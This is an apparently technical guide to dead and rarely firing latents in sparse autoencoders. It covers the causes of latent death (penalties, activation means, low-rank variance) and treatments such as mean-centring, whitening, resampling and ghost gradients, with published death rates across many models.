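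This matters more for large dictionaries, because their latents are rarer on average. The largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues had 33.6 million latents, with fewer than 300 active per token. On average, each latent therefore fired on less than 9 × 10⁻⁶ of tokens, or fewer than 90 times in 10 million tokens. A latent a hundred times rarer than that would have a 41% chance of counting as dead. The team counted 65% of the latents as dead, but some may only have been very rare. Lengthening the window and checking whether the count falls would test this.

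The weakest assumption in this calculation is that a latent fires independently on each token. A latent for an obscure topic may fire on ten tokens of one document and then not fire again for a long time. If firings come in bursts of b, the chance that the latent never fires in N tokens of text read in order is closer to exp(−pN/b). For p = 10⁻⁶, N = 10 million and bursts of ten, that is 37% instead of 0.0045%. Shuffling activations from many documents before training, as Bricken and colleagues and Anthropic both do, largely removes the problem, but it returns in an evaluation that reads a few long documents from start to finish.

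### Latents that fire but do no work

A longer window gives a better count of silent latents, but some latents that fire are still useless. Bricken and colleagues found many latents in what they called the ultralow density cluster, although they had expected each latent to end up either meaningful or completely dead. Latents in this cluster fired on around one token in ten million, and almost none were interpretable, while almost all of those in the more frequent group were.

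A latent that fires rarely can still be useful. Bricken and colleagues put the typical frequencies of their latents between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶, and they kept finding rarer features with larger dictionaries. A latent for a rarely used script, for example, should fire rarely. Ultra-low-frequency latents differ from useful rare ones in that their few firings have no recognisable subject and contribute almost nothing to the reconstruction.

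Bricken and colleagues describe some latents that the dead count misses as "de facto dead", and found that longer training killed more of them. A rise in the dead count late in a long run can therefore be harmless. If the number of working latents stays the same, the SAE has lost only latents that were already useless.

### Nanda's replication

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues in 2023, and they published a summary of his replication alongside their paper. He trained an SAE on the MLP layer of an open-source one-layer language model. No latents were dead by the usual count, but about 60% fired on fewer than one token in 10,000 and formed a separate peak in the histogram. Removing all of these latents lowered the loss recovered only from 92% to 91%.

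The encoder vectors of these latents were nearly identical. 97.5% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average, where 1 means the same direction. So the latents tended to fire together, and on one input 95% of them fired at once. But their decoder vectors were unrelated, so the group responded to a single direction in the input by writing thousands of different directions to the output, which reconstructs the input poorly.

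Nanda then trained a second SAE from a different random seed. It had the same kind of cluster, and the average encoder directions of the two clusters had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Nanda took the shared direction to reflect a real property of the language model, since an accident of initialisation would not repeat across seeds. Attempts to interpret the direction failed. Nanda also trained an SAE whose weights had to stay orthogonal to it, and that SAE formed a new cluster around a different direction.

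The run also shows how a frequency cutoff can fail. Every 120 million tokens, Nanda's code gave new weights to latents with a frequency below 10⁻⁵. After about 1.6 billion tokens, the cluster's frequencies began to rise and passed the cutoff, so the code stopped resetting those latents. By 2 billion tokens, most of them fired on a fraction of tokens between 10⁻⁴·⁵ and 10⁻⁴. A latent at the lower end of that range fires about 300 times in 10 million tokens, so even a window of one million tokens would not have flagged it.

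### Why the encoder directions agree

Anthropic's February 2024 explanation starts with a latent that has not found a useful decoder direction. Whenever this latent fires, it adds error to the reconstruction and incurs the L1 penalty, so the gradient always pushes its activation down. Over time, its weights on most of the model's neurons shrink towards zero.

Some weights do not shrink, because they help to keep the latent quiet. The latent's pre-activation is

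w · (x − b_dec) + b_enc

and its gradient with respect to w is simply x − b_dec. Certain neurons in the studied model are only weakly active across the whole dataset. For those neurons, x − b_dec is nearly the same number on every input. Each push to lower the pre-activation then moves the weight the same way, towards the sign opposite to that number. The product of the two becomes a steady negative amount, which works like an extra negative bias. If 50 such neurons each have an input of −0.1 and a weight of 0.4, for example, together they lower the pre-activation by 2 on every input.

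All the failing latents receive the same push from the same neurons, so their encoder vectors line up. This also explains why different seeds agree, since the weakly active neurons belong to the language model, not the SAE. The decoder vectors are not under this shared pressure, and Anthropic describes them as indistinguishable from random.

Working latents put similar weights on these neurons, but they also have large weights on other neurons, which determine when the latents fire. Anthropic concluded that the cluster consists of latents that were not yet fully dead, rather than a strange kind of feature. The L1 penalty had suppressed them before they learned a useful direction.

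The last stage of dying is slow because a ReLU latent gets a gradient only when it fires. With a batch size of 8,192, a latent with a firing frequency of 10⁻⁷ fires about once every 1,200 steps, or about 820 times in a million steps. This fits the finding that longer training kills more of the latents in the cluster.

The explanation is good but probably incomplete. Anthropic published it as an informal note and says it confirmed some of the implications on larger models, but gives no numbers. The late upward drift in Nanda's run is hard to reconcile with latents steadily dying. The note also doesn't explain why a new cluster formed when Nanda ruled out the first direction, though there may be more than one way for a latent to stay inactive.

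### Rare latents without rare features

The L1 penalty can't be the only cause of latents that almost never fire, because they also appear in SAEs trained without it. In a language model, such a latent could always represent a very rare feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could rule this out on their artificial data because they had set every feature's frequency.

One study counted dead latents over 1 million samples in SAEs with 4,096 latents. At an L0 of 15, the lowest it tested, the count rose for BatchTopK SAEs and especially for Matryoshka SAEs, even with an auxiliary loss. Closer inspection showed that these latents still fired occasionally, but much less often than the dead-latent window required.

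The rarest feature in this data was set to occur with a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁴. A latent that tracked it would fire about 500 times in a million samples, and the chance of it never firing would be effectively zero. Latents that hardly ever fire in this setting are therefore not tracking any single feature reliably. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the SAEs had settled into poor local minima, which is plausible, but they did not test this directly.

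On the same data, Matching Pursuit SAEs never had dead latents, and neither did L1 SAEs with penalty warm-up. So an L1 penalty need not kill latents if it increases slowly enough.

### Reading the firing-frequency histogram

The histogram of firing frequencies is more informative than the dead count, which can miss most of the damage. Its most important feature is whether the latents that fired at all form one peak or two.

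When there are two peaks, the right-hand one usually holds the working latents and the left-hand one the ultra-low-frequency latents. To compare runs quickly, Bricken and colleagues used the number of latents in the right-hand group and how often the rarest of them fired, and found both to be decent guides to the quality of an SAE. If the right-hand group extends further left as the dictionary grows, that is a good sign, because the SAE is picking up rarer features. If most of the added latents land in the left-hand peak, the increase in dictionary size is mostly wasted.

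The boundary has to come from the gap in each run's histogram. Nanda's cutoff of 10⁻⁴ suited his run, but it would have excluded most of the working latents in one of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries, where the main group was near 10⁻⁵.

In Bricken and colleagues' runs with many latents and a strong L1 penalty, the two groups often overlapped, with no gap between them. The team could still separate them by also plotting each latent's encoder bias and the dot product of its encoder vector w and decoder vector d. The dot product helps because a working latent should detect roughly the direction that it writes. If d is a unit vector and the input is d scaled by a, the latent should output about a, so w · d should be near 1. For a latent with a random decoder vector, w · d need not be near 1 and can be positive or negative.

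The far left of the plot needs some caution because a histogram built from N inputs can't show a frequency below 1/N and is mostly noise near that limit. For example, among latents with a true frequency of 10⁻⁷, 37% never fire in a sample of 10 million inputs, 37% fire once, 18% fire twice and the rest fire more often. The plot would spread these latents over several bars, even though their true frequencies are the same, and leave out the 37% that never fired. A peak near 1/N is worth measuring again on more data before interpreting it.

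### What published runs have accepted

There is no agreed limit on the share of dead latents. The table gives the shares that several teams reported at the end of training or, for *Attribution Graphs*, at recorded checkpoints. The number of live latents is calculated from the other columns.

| Source | Date | Latents | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 2024 | 131,072 | under 1% | about 130,000 |
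| Templeton and colleagues | May 2024 | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Templeton and colleagues | May 2024 | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Templeton and colleagues | May 2024 | 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |
| Gao and colleagues | June 2024 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |
| Bouchacourt and Brison | November 2026 | 3,072 | 1–5% | 2,900–3,040 |
| Bouchacourt and Brison, no auxiliary loss | November 2026 | 9,216 | 4–29% | 6,500–8,800 |
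| Bouchacourt and Brison, auxiliary loss | November 2026 | 9,216 | 0.4–2% | 9,030–9,180 |
| *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* | November 2026 | 16,384 | at most 3 latents | at least 16,381 |

Templeton and colleagues published and used their largest SAE even though 65% of its latents were dead. It still had over four times as many live latents as their next largest, but they had to train nearly three latents for each live one. Gao and colleagues got more live latents from a dictionary half the size. When they took no measures against dead latents, up to 90% died and the reconstruction error was substantially worse.

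A few dead latents may not visibly change the reconstruction error. In the neutrino study, the autoencoder had 286 dead latents without the auxiliary loss and none with it, but reconstruction quality was practically the same.

Comparisons should also hold L0 fixed. In Bouchacourt and Brison's larger SAEs without the auxiliary loss, 29% of latents were dead with 64 active per input, 14% with 128 and 4% with 256. There was a similar pattern over time in the weather-model study, where the sparser SAEs took much longer to reduce their dead latents and some never used the whole dictionary.

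In a dictionary of up to about a million latents, trained with a current recipe and measured over 10 million varied inputs, it is normal for a few percent of latents to be dead. If ten percent or more are dead at that size, the run is worth investigating, starting with the histogram. For dictionaries of many millions of latents, published figures vary too widely to support a firm limit, and comparing the number of live latents is more useful than comparing the percentage dead.

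## Why latents die

SAEs trained with similar recipes can end with a few dead latents or with most of the dictionary dead. Some dead latents fired for a while during training and then stopped. Others never fired, because the geometry of the activations kept them inactive from initialization. A weaker sparsity penalty can prevent the first problem but not the second.

### No gradient reaches a silent latent

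Take a latent with encoder vector w, decoder vector v and value f on an input x, and let r be the reconstruction error x − x̂. The gradients of the squared error on this input are

gradient for w = −2 (r · v) s (x − b_dec)

gradient for v = −2 f r

Here s is 1 if the latent fires on x and 0 if it doesn't. When the latent is silent, s and f are both zero, so neither vector gets a gradient. The latent's encoder bias gets none either, because its gradient also has s as a factor. A latent that is silent on every input therefore can't learn to fire, however badly the SAE reconstructs those inputs. This is why the dead latent in Tang and colleagues' small example can't take over one of the two features.

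A dead latent can start firing again only if something outside it changes. Its pre-activation is w · (x − b_dec) + b_enc. All the latents share b_dec, which keeps updating as long as some of them fire, and this can raise the dead latent's pre-activation. In a TopK SAE, a latent can also start firing because the pre-activations that used to exceed its own have shrunk. Among treatments, AuxK gives the latent a gradient, and resampling gives it new weights.

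### The dead count at step 0

Passing about 100,000 activations through the untrained SAE and counting the latents that never fire shows whether latents died before or during training. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* that the count levels off at around that sample size. The dead count in the training log can't replace this test, because it may start at zero and rise only after the window for declaring a latent dead has passed.

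A high count of dead latents at step 0 means the activations are the problem. If the count starts near zero and climbs later, training is the cause, and the penalty and learning rate are the first things to check. When the count starts high, its slope shows whether the SAE is recovering. A steep early fall followed by a long, slow decline is typical of activations with a moderately large mean.

### How a large mean silences latents

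Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with identical settings on many different models. Almost no latents were dead on the language model GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. In ESM3, a protein language model, the share ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the layer.

In the layers with many dead latents, a few dimensions of the activation vector had large values that barely changed from token to token. To see why this matters, let μ be the mean activation. At initialisation the biases are zero, so the pre-activation splits into two parts:

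w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

A latent's pre-activation is the sum of a constant shift, which is the same for every input, and a signal that depends on what the input contains. The latent responds to content only if the shift is small compared with the signal. If the shift is large and negative, no signal can lift the pre-activation above zero, and the latent never fires. A large positive shift makes the latent fire on every input, which is a different fault covered in its own section.

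Outlier severity, γ, is ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖, the length of the mean vector divided by the length of the vector of per-dimension standard deviations. Suppose an activation has 4,096 dimensions, one always close to 1,000 and the rest varying around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Then ‖μ‖ is 1,000, ‖σ‖ is about 64 and γ is about 15.6. A random unit vector has an entry of about ±0.016 in the large dimension, so the mean typically shifts its dot product with the activation by about +16 or −16, while the signal has a standard deviation of only 1.

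### The share of latents dead at initialisation

Simon and colleagues turn this into a formula. The projection of a random unit vector onto a fixed vector a is roughly Gaussian, with standard deviation ‖a‖/√d. The shift therefore has a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d across latents, and each latent's signal has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d across inputs.

A latent with a negative shift survives if the signal outweighs the shift on at least one of N inputs. The largest of N Gaussian draws is typically about C standard deviations above the mean, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For N = 100,000, C is 4.26. The latent is dead if its shift lies below −C‖σ‖/√d, and the share of latents with such a shift is

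P(never above zero) = Φ(−C/γ)

The dimension d cancels, so the formula applies equally to wide and narrow models. The paper calls these latents dead-by-ReLU. As γ grows, their share approaches 50%, because half of all random directions point away from the mean.

A TopK SAE adds another way to die. A latent with a positive pre-activation still never fires if k others always beat it, and the paper calls such latents dead-by-TopK. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023) had already described this problem in other TopK networks, where a few units that happen to start closest to the data can win on every input. When γ is large, the shifts differ so much between latents that the signal rarely changes their order, and almost the same k latents win every time. The bar is then the shift that only k of the n latents exceed. It lies t_k standard deviations above zero, where t_k = Φ⁻¹(1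 − k/n). Replacing zero with this bar gives

P(never in the top k) ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

For k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42. At γ = 8, C/γ is 0.53, so the two formulas give Φ(−0.53) = 0.30 and Φ(1.89) = 0.97. At γ = 20, C/γ is 0.21, and the formulas give 0.42 and 0.986.

| γ | Never above zero | Never in the top 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 20 | 42% | 98.6% |
| very large | 50% | 99.2% |

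The last column includes the latents that are never above zero, since they can't reach the top k either. At γ = 8, about 30% of the latents are always negative, and another 67% are positive on some inputs but never reach the top k.

The choice of window matters much less here than for rare latents. At γ = 8, the formula gives the share of latents that never rise above zero as 32% over 10,000 inputs and 28% over a million.

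### How well γ predicts death

On artificial activations, raising γ always increased the number of dead latents. This happened whether Simon and colleagues increased the mean or reduced the variation around it, which is good evidence that the number of dead latents depends on the ratio of the two. The result also held for dictionaries from 10 to 100 times the input dimension and for k from 5 to 100.

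They then measured γ and the initial death rate in 454 combinations of model and layer, taken from 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between the two was 0.82 for latents that were never above zero and 0.89 for those that never reached the top k. This shows only that γ puts the layers in roughly the right order, but the predicted death rates can also be close to the measured ones. For AlphaFold3, which has a γ of about 15, the TopK formula predicts that 98% of latents will be dead at initialisation, and about 98% were.

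The formula for latents that are never above zero predicts too many deaths when the activations have heavy tails, meaning more extreme values than a Gaussian. On layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal in 100,000 inputs was typically 8.0 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for a Gaussian. The formula predicts that a latent with a shift of −6 standard deviations is dead, but on that layer it fires occasionally. In some layers of ESM3 and ESM2-650M, another protein model, heavy tails made the death rate 5 to 15% lower than predicted. You can check for heavy tails by computing the excess kurtosis of each activation dimension, which is zero for a Gaussian. The formula is close when the excess kurtosis is below about 0.3.

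The TopK formula assumes that the same latents are in the top k on every input. This is only true when γ is large, so the formula becomes accurate above a γ of about 3.

The measured value of γ also depends on whether the activations are normalized first. Simon and colleagues apply LayerNorm to each token, which gives the activation vectors similar lengths. The length of a token's vector doesn't affect which latents win on it, but large differences in length between tokens inflate ‖σ‖ and make the measured γ too small. Without LayerNorm, the correlation between γ and latent death across the layers of DINOv3-7B, a vision model, was −0.61, which has the wrong sign.

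### Why training repairs the damage slowly

In principle, the SAE can remove the shift caused by a large mean on its own, by learning a b_dec equal to μ. Simon and colleagues followed this process on artificial data for up to 2 million steps.

At γ = 20, latents that were positive but never in the top k recovered within about 200,000 steps. The latents in the top k initially fired on every input and grew until they reproduced the mean. Their values then shrank, which let others into the top k. Latents that were always negative recovered much more slowly. With b_dec frozen, they stayed dead for the whole run, while the positive latents recovered almost as before. So an always-negative latent can only recover through changes in b_dec.

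| γ | Share of the mean learned by b_dec |
|---|---|
| 5 or less | about 99% after 200,000 steps |
| about 20 | about 90% after 2 million steps |
| 30 or more | 50–70% after 2 million steps |

At a γ of 30 or more, the dead share levelled off at 75 to 90% and was still there after 2 million steps.

The bias is slow partly because Adam changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 0.00005, a bias entry needs about 20 million steps to cover an offset of 1,000. An encoder weight changes by the same amount per step, but an input of 1,000 multiplies that change, so the pre-activation moves by about 0.05. The working latents can therefore learn to reproduce the mean long before the bias does.

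Once they have done so, little error remains to push the bias further. In one test at γ = 20, the bias learned 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps when all other weights were frozen. When all the weights trained together, it had learned only 87% after a million steps.

The dead count can stay flat during this period even though many individual latents change state. As the winning latents shrink, some of them and their neighbours drop below zero and become dead-by-ReLU. At γ = 20, these new deaths cancelled about half of the TopK recovery, and at γ = 30 or more they cancelled nearly all of it. Logging the two groups separately makes these changes visible. A dead latent is dead-by-ReLU if its largest pre-activation over the evaluation inputs is below zero, and dead-by-TopK if it is above zero.

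γ predicts how many latents start dead, but the recovery time depends on the absolute size of the mean. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both had a γ of about 15, and both started with about 98% of latents dead. AlphaFold3's mean had a length of about 80,000, compared with about 500 for the ESM3 layer. After the same amount of training, 98% of the latents were still dead on AlphaFold3 and 83% on ESM3.

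### Subtracting the mean

If a constant shift kills latents, removing it before training should prevent the deaths. Simon and colleagues did this by starting b_dec at the centre of the activations instead of at zero, which is called mean-centring. The share of dead latents at initialisation fell from 83% to almost nothing on ESM3, and from 98% to less than 5% on AlphaFold3. Because nothing else about the SAEs had changed, this strongly supports the explanation.

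The benefit lasted through training. On layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of an uncentred run and almost none at the end of a centred one. The recovered latents were also useful. The SAEs were tested on 187 known biological concepts, and a concept counted as captured if at least one latent identified it well. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 concepts, while an uncentred SAE with 8,192 latents captured 73.

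Stevens's guide *Training SAEs*, last updated in November 2025, recommends skipping this step and starting b_dec at zero, because the model can learn the mean. This is good advice when γ is small. Centring made little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia, and Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried. But even at a γ of 5, the bias may need 200,000 steps to learn the mean, which is about 820 million tokens at their batch size of 4,096, and many runs are no longer than that. At a γ of 20 or more, the advice fails for runs of any practical length.

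Stevens also scales the data so that the average activation has length √d. This leaves γ unchanged but shortens the distance the bias has to travel, so it should speed up the recovery. Scaling alone is probably not enough. When Simon and colleagues rescaled each token to that length after LayerNorm, the share of dead latents on ESM3 fell to about 20%, but the SAE captured fewer biological concepts than one trained without any preprocessing.

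Past practice has varied for similar reasons. According to Simon and colleagues, Anthropic started the bias at the mean in 2023 and later stopped doing so. Gao and colleagues kept the step, explaining only that it helps training. Both groups worked on language models, where either choice can succeed.

Centring adds no overhead once training has begun, so it is a sensible default, but the ordinary average can be the wrong centre. In four of the 19 models, a few tokens with enormous activations pulled the average away from the typical token. On layer 16 of ModernBERT, a language model, 55% of latents were dead at initialisation without centring and 89% after subtracting the average. Subtracting the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, left none dead. A sample of 500 tokens was enough to estimate it. OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University,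 also recommends the geometric median for the starting bias in *Sparse Autoencoder (SAE)*, a guide to its software library.

Centring also works for other activation rules. In JumpReLU SAEs on DINOv2-L, a vision model, it reduced the share of dead latents from 63% to zero. On AlphaFold3 it also left no dead latents, but L0 ended above 640, when the target was 64. L0 has to be checked alongside the dead count, because removing dead latents by making the SAE ten times less sparse doesn't solve the problem.

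### When the variance lies in too few directions

Centring failed on one model in the main comparison, the genomic model Evo 1. After centring, 73% of its latents were still dead at initialisation, and about 58% remained dead after training. All of them were dead-by-TopK, because centring had removed the constant shift.

The cause was the spread of the activations around their mean. Four of Evo 1's 4,096 principal components (the independent directions of greatest variance) held 99% of the variance. The pre-activation of a latent with encoder vector w has variance wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If w lines up with one of the four large directions, the pre-activation varies widely and often reaches the top k, but if w lines up with none of them, it hardly varies. On Evo 1, the median pre-activation variance of the live latents was 2.9 times that of the dead ones.

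Whether a latent survives depends partly on its variance and partly on which inputs it peaks on. A latent with moderate variance may follow the same underlying direction as a stronger one, in which case both peak on the same inputs and the stronger one always outcompetes it. A weaker latent can survive if it peaks on inputs where the strong ones have low values.

Effective rank measures how many directions share the variance. Divide each component's variance by the total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and compute

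effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective rank is d if the variance is equal in all d directions, and 1 if one direction has all the variance. Simon and colleagues recommend doing more than centring when the effective rank is below about 2% of d. The table gives the share of latents they found dead at initialisation in some of the layers where centring worked least well in each model.

| Model and layer | Effective rank, % of dimensions | No preprocessing | Centred | Whitened |
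|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 1, layer 14 | 0.07 | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 1 | 0.12 | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| ESM2-3B, layer 1 | 1.2 | 98% | 26% | 0% |
| DINOv2-L, layer 1 | 1.3 | 56% | 2% | 0% |
| ESM3, layer 1 | 1.4 | 99% | 21% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, layer 4 | 1.8 | 61% | 0% | 0% |
| ESM2-650M, layer 1 | 7.9 | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 46 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The 2% rule catches every bad case but also flags some harmless ones. Of the eight models below 2% in the full comparison, three had at most 2.3% of latents dead after centring. A low effective rank is therefore a reason to count the dead latents of a centred SAE at step 0 before changing anything else. The count takes only a few minutes.

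### Whitening

The last column of the table uses PCA whitening, which rotates the activations onto their principal components and rescales each component to a variance of 1. If E is the matrix of principal directions and D the diagonal matrix of their variances, the whitened activation is

z = D^(−1/2) Eᵀ (x − μ)

After full whitening, every direction has the same variance, so no latent starts with an advantage. Partial whitening can be enough. Simon and colleagues raised each variance to the power 1 − α, so that α = 0 changes nothing and α = 1 is full whitening. On Evo 1, the initial deaths fell steadily as α increased and reached zero at about 0.6. At that setting, a direction that started with 1,000 times the variance of another ends up with only about 16 times as much. Rescaling each original dimension separately, without the rotation, only reduced the deaths from 73% to 49%, because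 it leaves the correlations between dimensions in place.

If the loss is computed on whitened activations, the SAE has to reconstruct a direction that held a thousandth of the variance as accurately as the largest one, and some of the small directions may be noise. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, reverse the whitening before they compute the loss. In their tests on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the explained variance of TopK SAEs still fell from 0.84 to 0.79, but the accuracy of using a single latent to classify texts by concept rose from 0.75 to 0.81. Lower explained variance in a whitened run is therefore not in itself a sign of failure.

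### Attention outputs

In language models, SAEs trained on attention outputs, the vectors that an attention layer adds to the residual stream, often have the highest death rates. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found that attention outputs have an effective rank of about 60% of their dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at three layers of Llama-3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, and counted a latent as dead if it did not activate for 10 million tokens.

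| Layer and activations | Effective rank | Dead at L0 = 32 | Dead at L0 = 64 | Dead at L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90% | 76% | 57% |
| 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 15, attention output | 2,506 | 80% | 55% | 26% |
| 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 46% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70% | 57% | 39% |
| 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

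These effective ranks can't be compared with the 2% rule because Wang and colleagues compute the shares from singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations, while Simon and colleagues use variances. For two directions with variances of 9 and 1, the first method gives an effective rank of 1.76 and the second gives 1.38. An attention output at 60% is still far less extreme than Evo 1.

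The table supports a link between low rank and death, but rank alone can't explain the differences. The residual streams at the three layers have almost the same effective rank, yet at an L0 of 32, the SAEs trained on them had 7%, 46% and 0.3% dead latents. Wang and colleagues also started b_dec at zero, so a large activation mean may have contributed to some of these deaths. They describe the link with rank as a strong correlation and leave the causal mechanism open.

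Active Subspace Initialization reduces dead latents by changing the SAE's starting weights, without changing the data. It finds the directions in which the activations vary most and projects the SAE's random starting vectors onto them. With 768 directions at layer 15 and an L0 of 50, the number of dead latents fell from about 16,100 to 4, and the normalised MSE fell from 0.334 to 0.317. Projecting onto 768 random directions instead made every measure worse, so the benefit comes from choosing the right directions and not just from using fewer.

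The method helped very little on the residual stream at layer 15. It also failed when the SAE started with a high L0 that came down during training, because the latents drifted out of the chosen subspace while L0 was high. On Evo 1, where the effective rank is about 3, a subspace of 768 dimensions still contains the same few dominant directions. Simon and colleagues got low death rates there only with one or two directions, which forces the whole dictionary to start on a line or a plane. The OpenMOSS guide suggests starting with about half the model's dimensions and adjusting from there. For activations as concentrated as Evo 1's, whitening is the better choice.

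### Deaths during training

Most of an SAE's latents can die during training even if all of them were alive at the start. Simon and colleagues trained centred ReLU SAEs on layer 37 of Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image-generating model. No latents were dead at initialisation, but about 80% died during training with an L1 coefficient of 0.1. The penalty probably suppressed them before they could learn a useful direction, as Anthropic described for ultra-low-frequency latents. Reducing k during a TopK run can have a similar effect, since fewer latents are active on each input.

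A high learning rate can kill latents by overshooting. In the worst case, all the changes that one Adam step makes to w push the pre-activation in the same direction, moving it by the learning rate times the sum of the absolute values of the input's entries. If the input has 4,096 entries with an average absolute value of 1, the pre-activation moves by about 0.4 at a learning rate of 0.0001 and about 4 at 0.001. The pre-activation of a random unit-length latent on such inputs has a standard deviation of about 1, so a single bad step at the higher rate could take a latent from firing regularly to almost never firing.

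The evidence that high learning rates kill latents is weaker than the evidence that the penalty does. Simon and colleagues list high learning rates as a cause, but in their sweep on artificial data with a γ of 40, centred SAEs had less than 6% of latents dead at learning rates spanning two orders of magnitude. Uncentred SAEs had over 84% dead at every rate except the highest. The main problem for the uncentred SAEs was the data's mean, and a higher rate probably helped because it let the bias learn faster. A higher learning rate can therefore raise or lower the dead count, depending on whether the data has been centred.

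Adam can also push a latent further down after it has gone silent. Its momentum, a running average of past gradients, keeps moving the weights when the current gradient is zero. With the usual setting of 0.9, the leftover momentum adds up to about nine more steps the size of the last one. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* identified this stale momentum as a cause of death in TopK networks, where units kept dying over time under Adam. With plain gradient descent, which has no momentum, deaths jumped suddenly and then stopped. More units died at lower learning rates, because they hadn't moved close enough to the data by the time the competition for the top k began.

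## Treatments for dead latents and what their success reveals

A dead latent gets no gradient, so in ordinary training it revives only if changes elsewhere in the SAE happen to make it activate again, which can take longer than the run lasts. Researchers have therefore tried replacing the weights of dead latents or adding a loss term that gives them a gradient, and some newer training methods aim to prevent latents from dying. Most treatments work only on some causes of death, so whether one succeeds also helps diagnose the cause.

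### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues resampled dead latents at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a million-step run. Each time, they followed the same procedure:

1. Find the latents that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs with probability proportional to the square of its loss. An input with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to come up.
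4. Scale the drawn input to unit length and use it as the latent's decoder vector.
5. Point the encoder vector the same way, with 0.2 times the average length of the live latents' encoder vectors, and set the encoder bias to zero.
6. Clear Adam's running averages for every weight that changed.

The short encoder vector makes the new latent fire only weakly, on inputs similar to the one it came from, so that it disturbs the rest of the SAE as little as possible.

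Resampling lowered the total loss and put more latents in the interpretable peak of the frequency histogram. It also worked better than giving dead latents new random weights, so the choice of direction matters. However, Bricken and colleagues did not rigorously ablate their training changes, and they describe the evidence for them as anecdotal.

The logged dead count falls to zero at each resampling step and stays there for a while whether or not resampling worked, because a new latent can't count as dead until it has been silent for a full window. The useful reading is the one just before the next resampling. If 5,000 latents were dead at the first resampling and 4,800 at the second, better starting points haven't solved the problem, and something in the run is still killing latents. The final count is a poor test of resampling, since the last resampling came a tenth of the way through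 training and any latent that died later stayed dead.

The recipe is also less suited to activations with a large mean. It copies raw inputs, which in that case all point in nearly the same direction. Two random inputs have a cosine similarity of about γ²/(1 + γ²), which is 0.985 at γ = 8. The new decoder vectors would then be near-copies of one another, all pointing along the mean. Subtracting the mean first avoids this.

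### Ghost gradients

In January 2024, Anthropic proposed ghost gradients as a better alternative to resampling. The method adds a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed. A latent counts as dead after 2 million inputs without firing, and each training step then has four extra parts:

1. Compute the reconstruction error r = x − x̂.
2. Run the dead latents alone, with an exponential in place of the ReLU. The exponential is always positive and always has a gradient.
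3. Scale their combined output to half the length of r.
4. Take the MSE between r and this output, rescale it to equal the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total.

Training treats both scale factors as constants. The dead latents' output always has a smaller norm than the error they should match, so the gradient tends to raise their pre-activations until they fire.

With this method, Anthropic reported very few dead latents, often none, and results at least as good as those from resampling at the same number of live latents. The method roughly doubled the compute, but still looked worthwhile because more than half of the latents in very large SAEs could be dead even with resampling.

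The evidence for ghost gradients weakened within a month. In February, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had marked every latent as dead for the first part of training, so ghost gradients had been acting on the whole dictionary. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. The team also reported that it had seen the large gains in one-layer models and little difference in early experiments on larger models, and that it didn't understand well when or why the method helped.

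In March, Anthropic wrote that bug fixes and other changes had lowered its training losses, and that several earlier interventions no longer helped meaningfully. The January and February posts now have notes pointing to the March post for the team's changed view of ghost gradients. By April, Anthropic had stopped using ghost gradients and resampling, because fewer than 1% of its latents died without them and neither method lowered the loss.

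Unlike the 2023 recipe, the April one initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, raised λ from zero, and weighted each latent's L1 penalty by the length of its decoder vector, which was no longer fixed at 1. Anthropic thought the last change mattered most for the loss but had not tested every decision separately, so it isn't clear which changes kept the latents alive.

Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* offers an explanation for the helpful bug. The team tested ghost gradients on models ranging from one layer to Pythia-2.8B. The original version kept latents alive and worked better than no treatment, but at a given L0 its SAEs typically recovered less of the language model's loss than SAEs trained with resampling.

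The team traced this to the scaling step. It fixes the size of the dead latents' combined output, so each dead latent gets a larger update when fewer latents are dead. A single dead latent in a wide SAE would get an update orders of magnitude larger than if much of the dictionary were dead. Multiplying the loss term by the fraction of latents that are dead corrected this and made ghost gradients about as good as resampling for L0 between 20 and 100.

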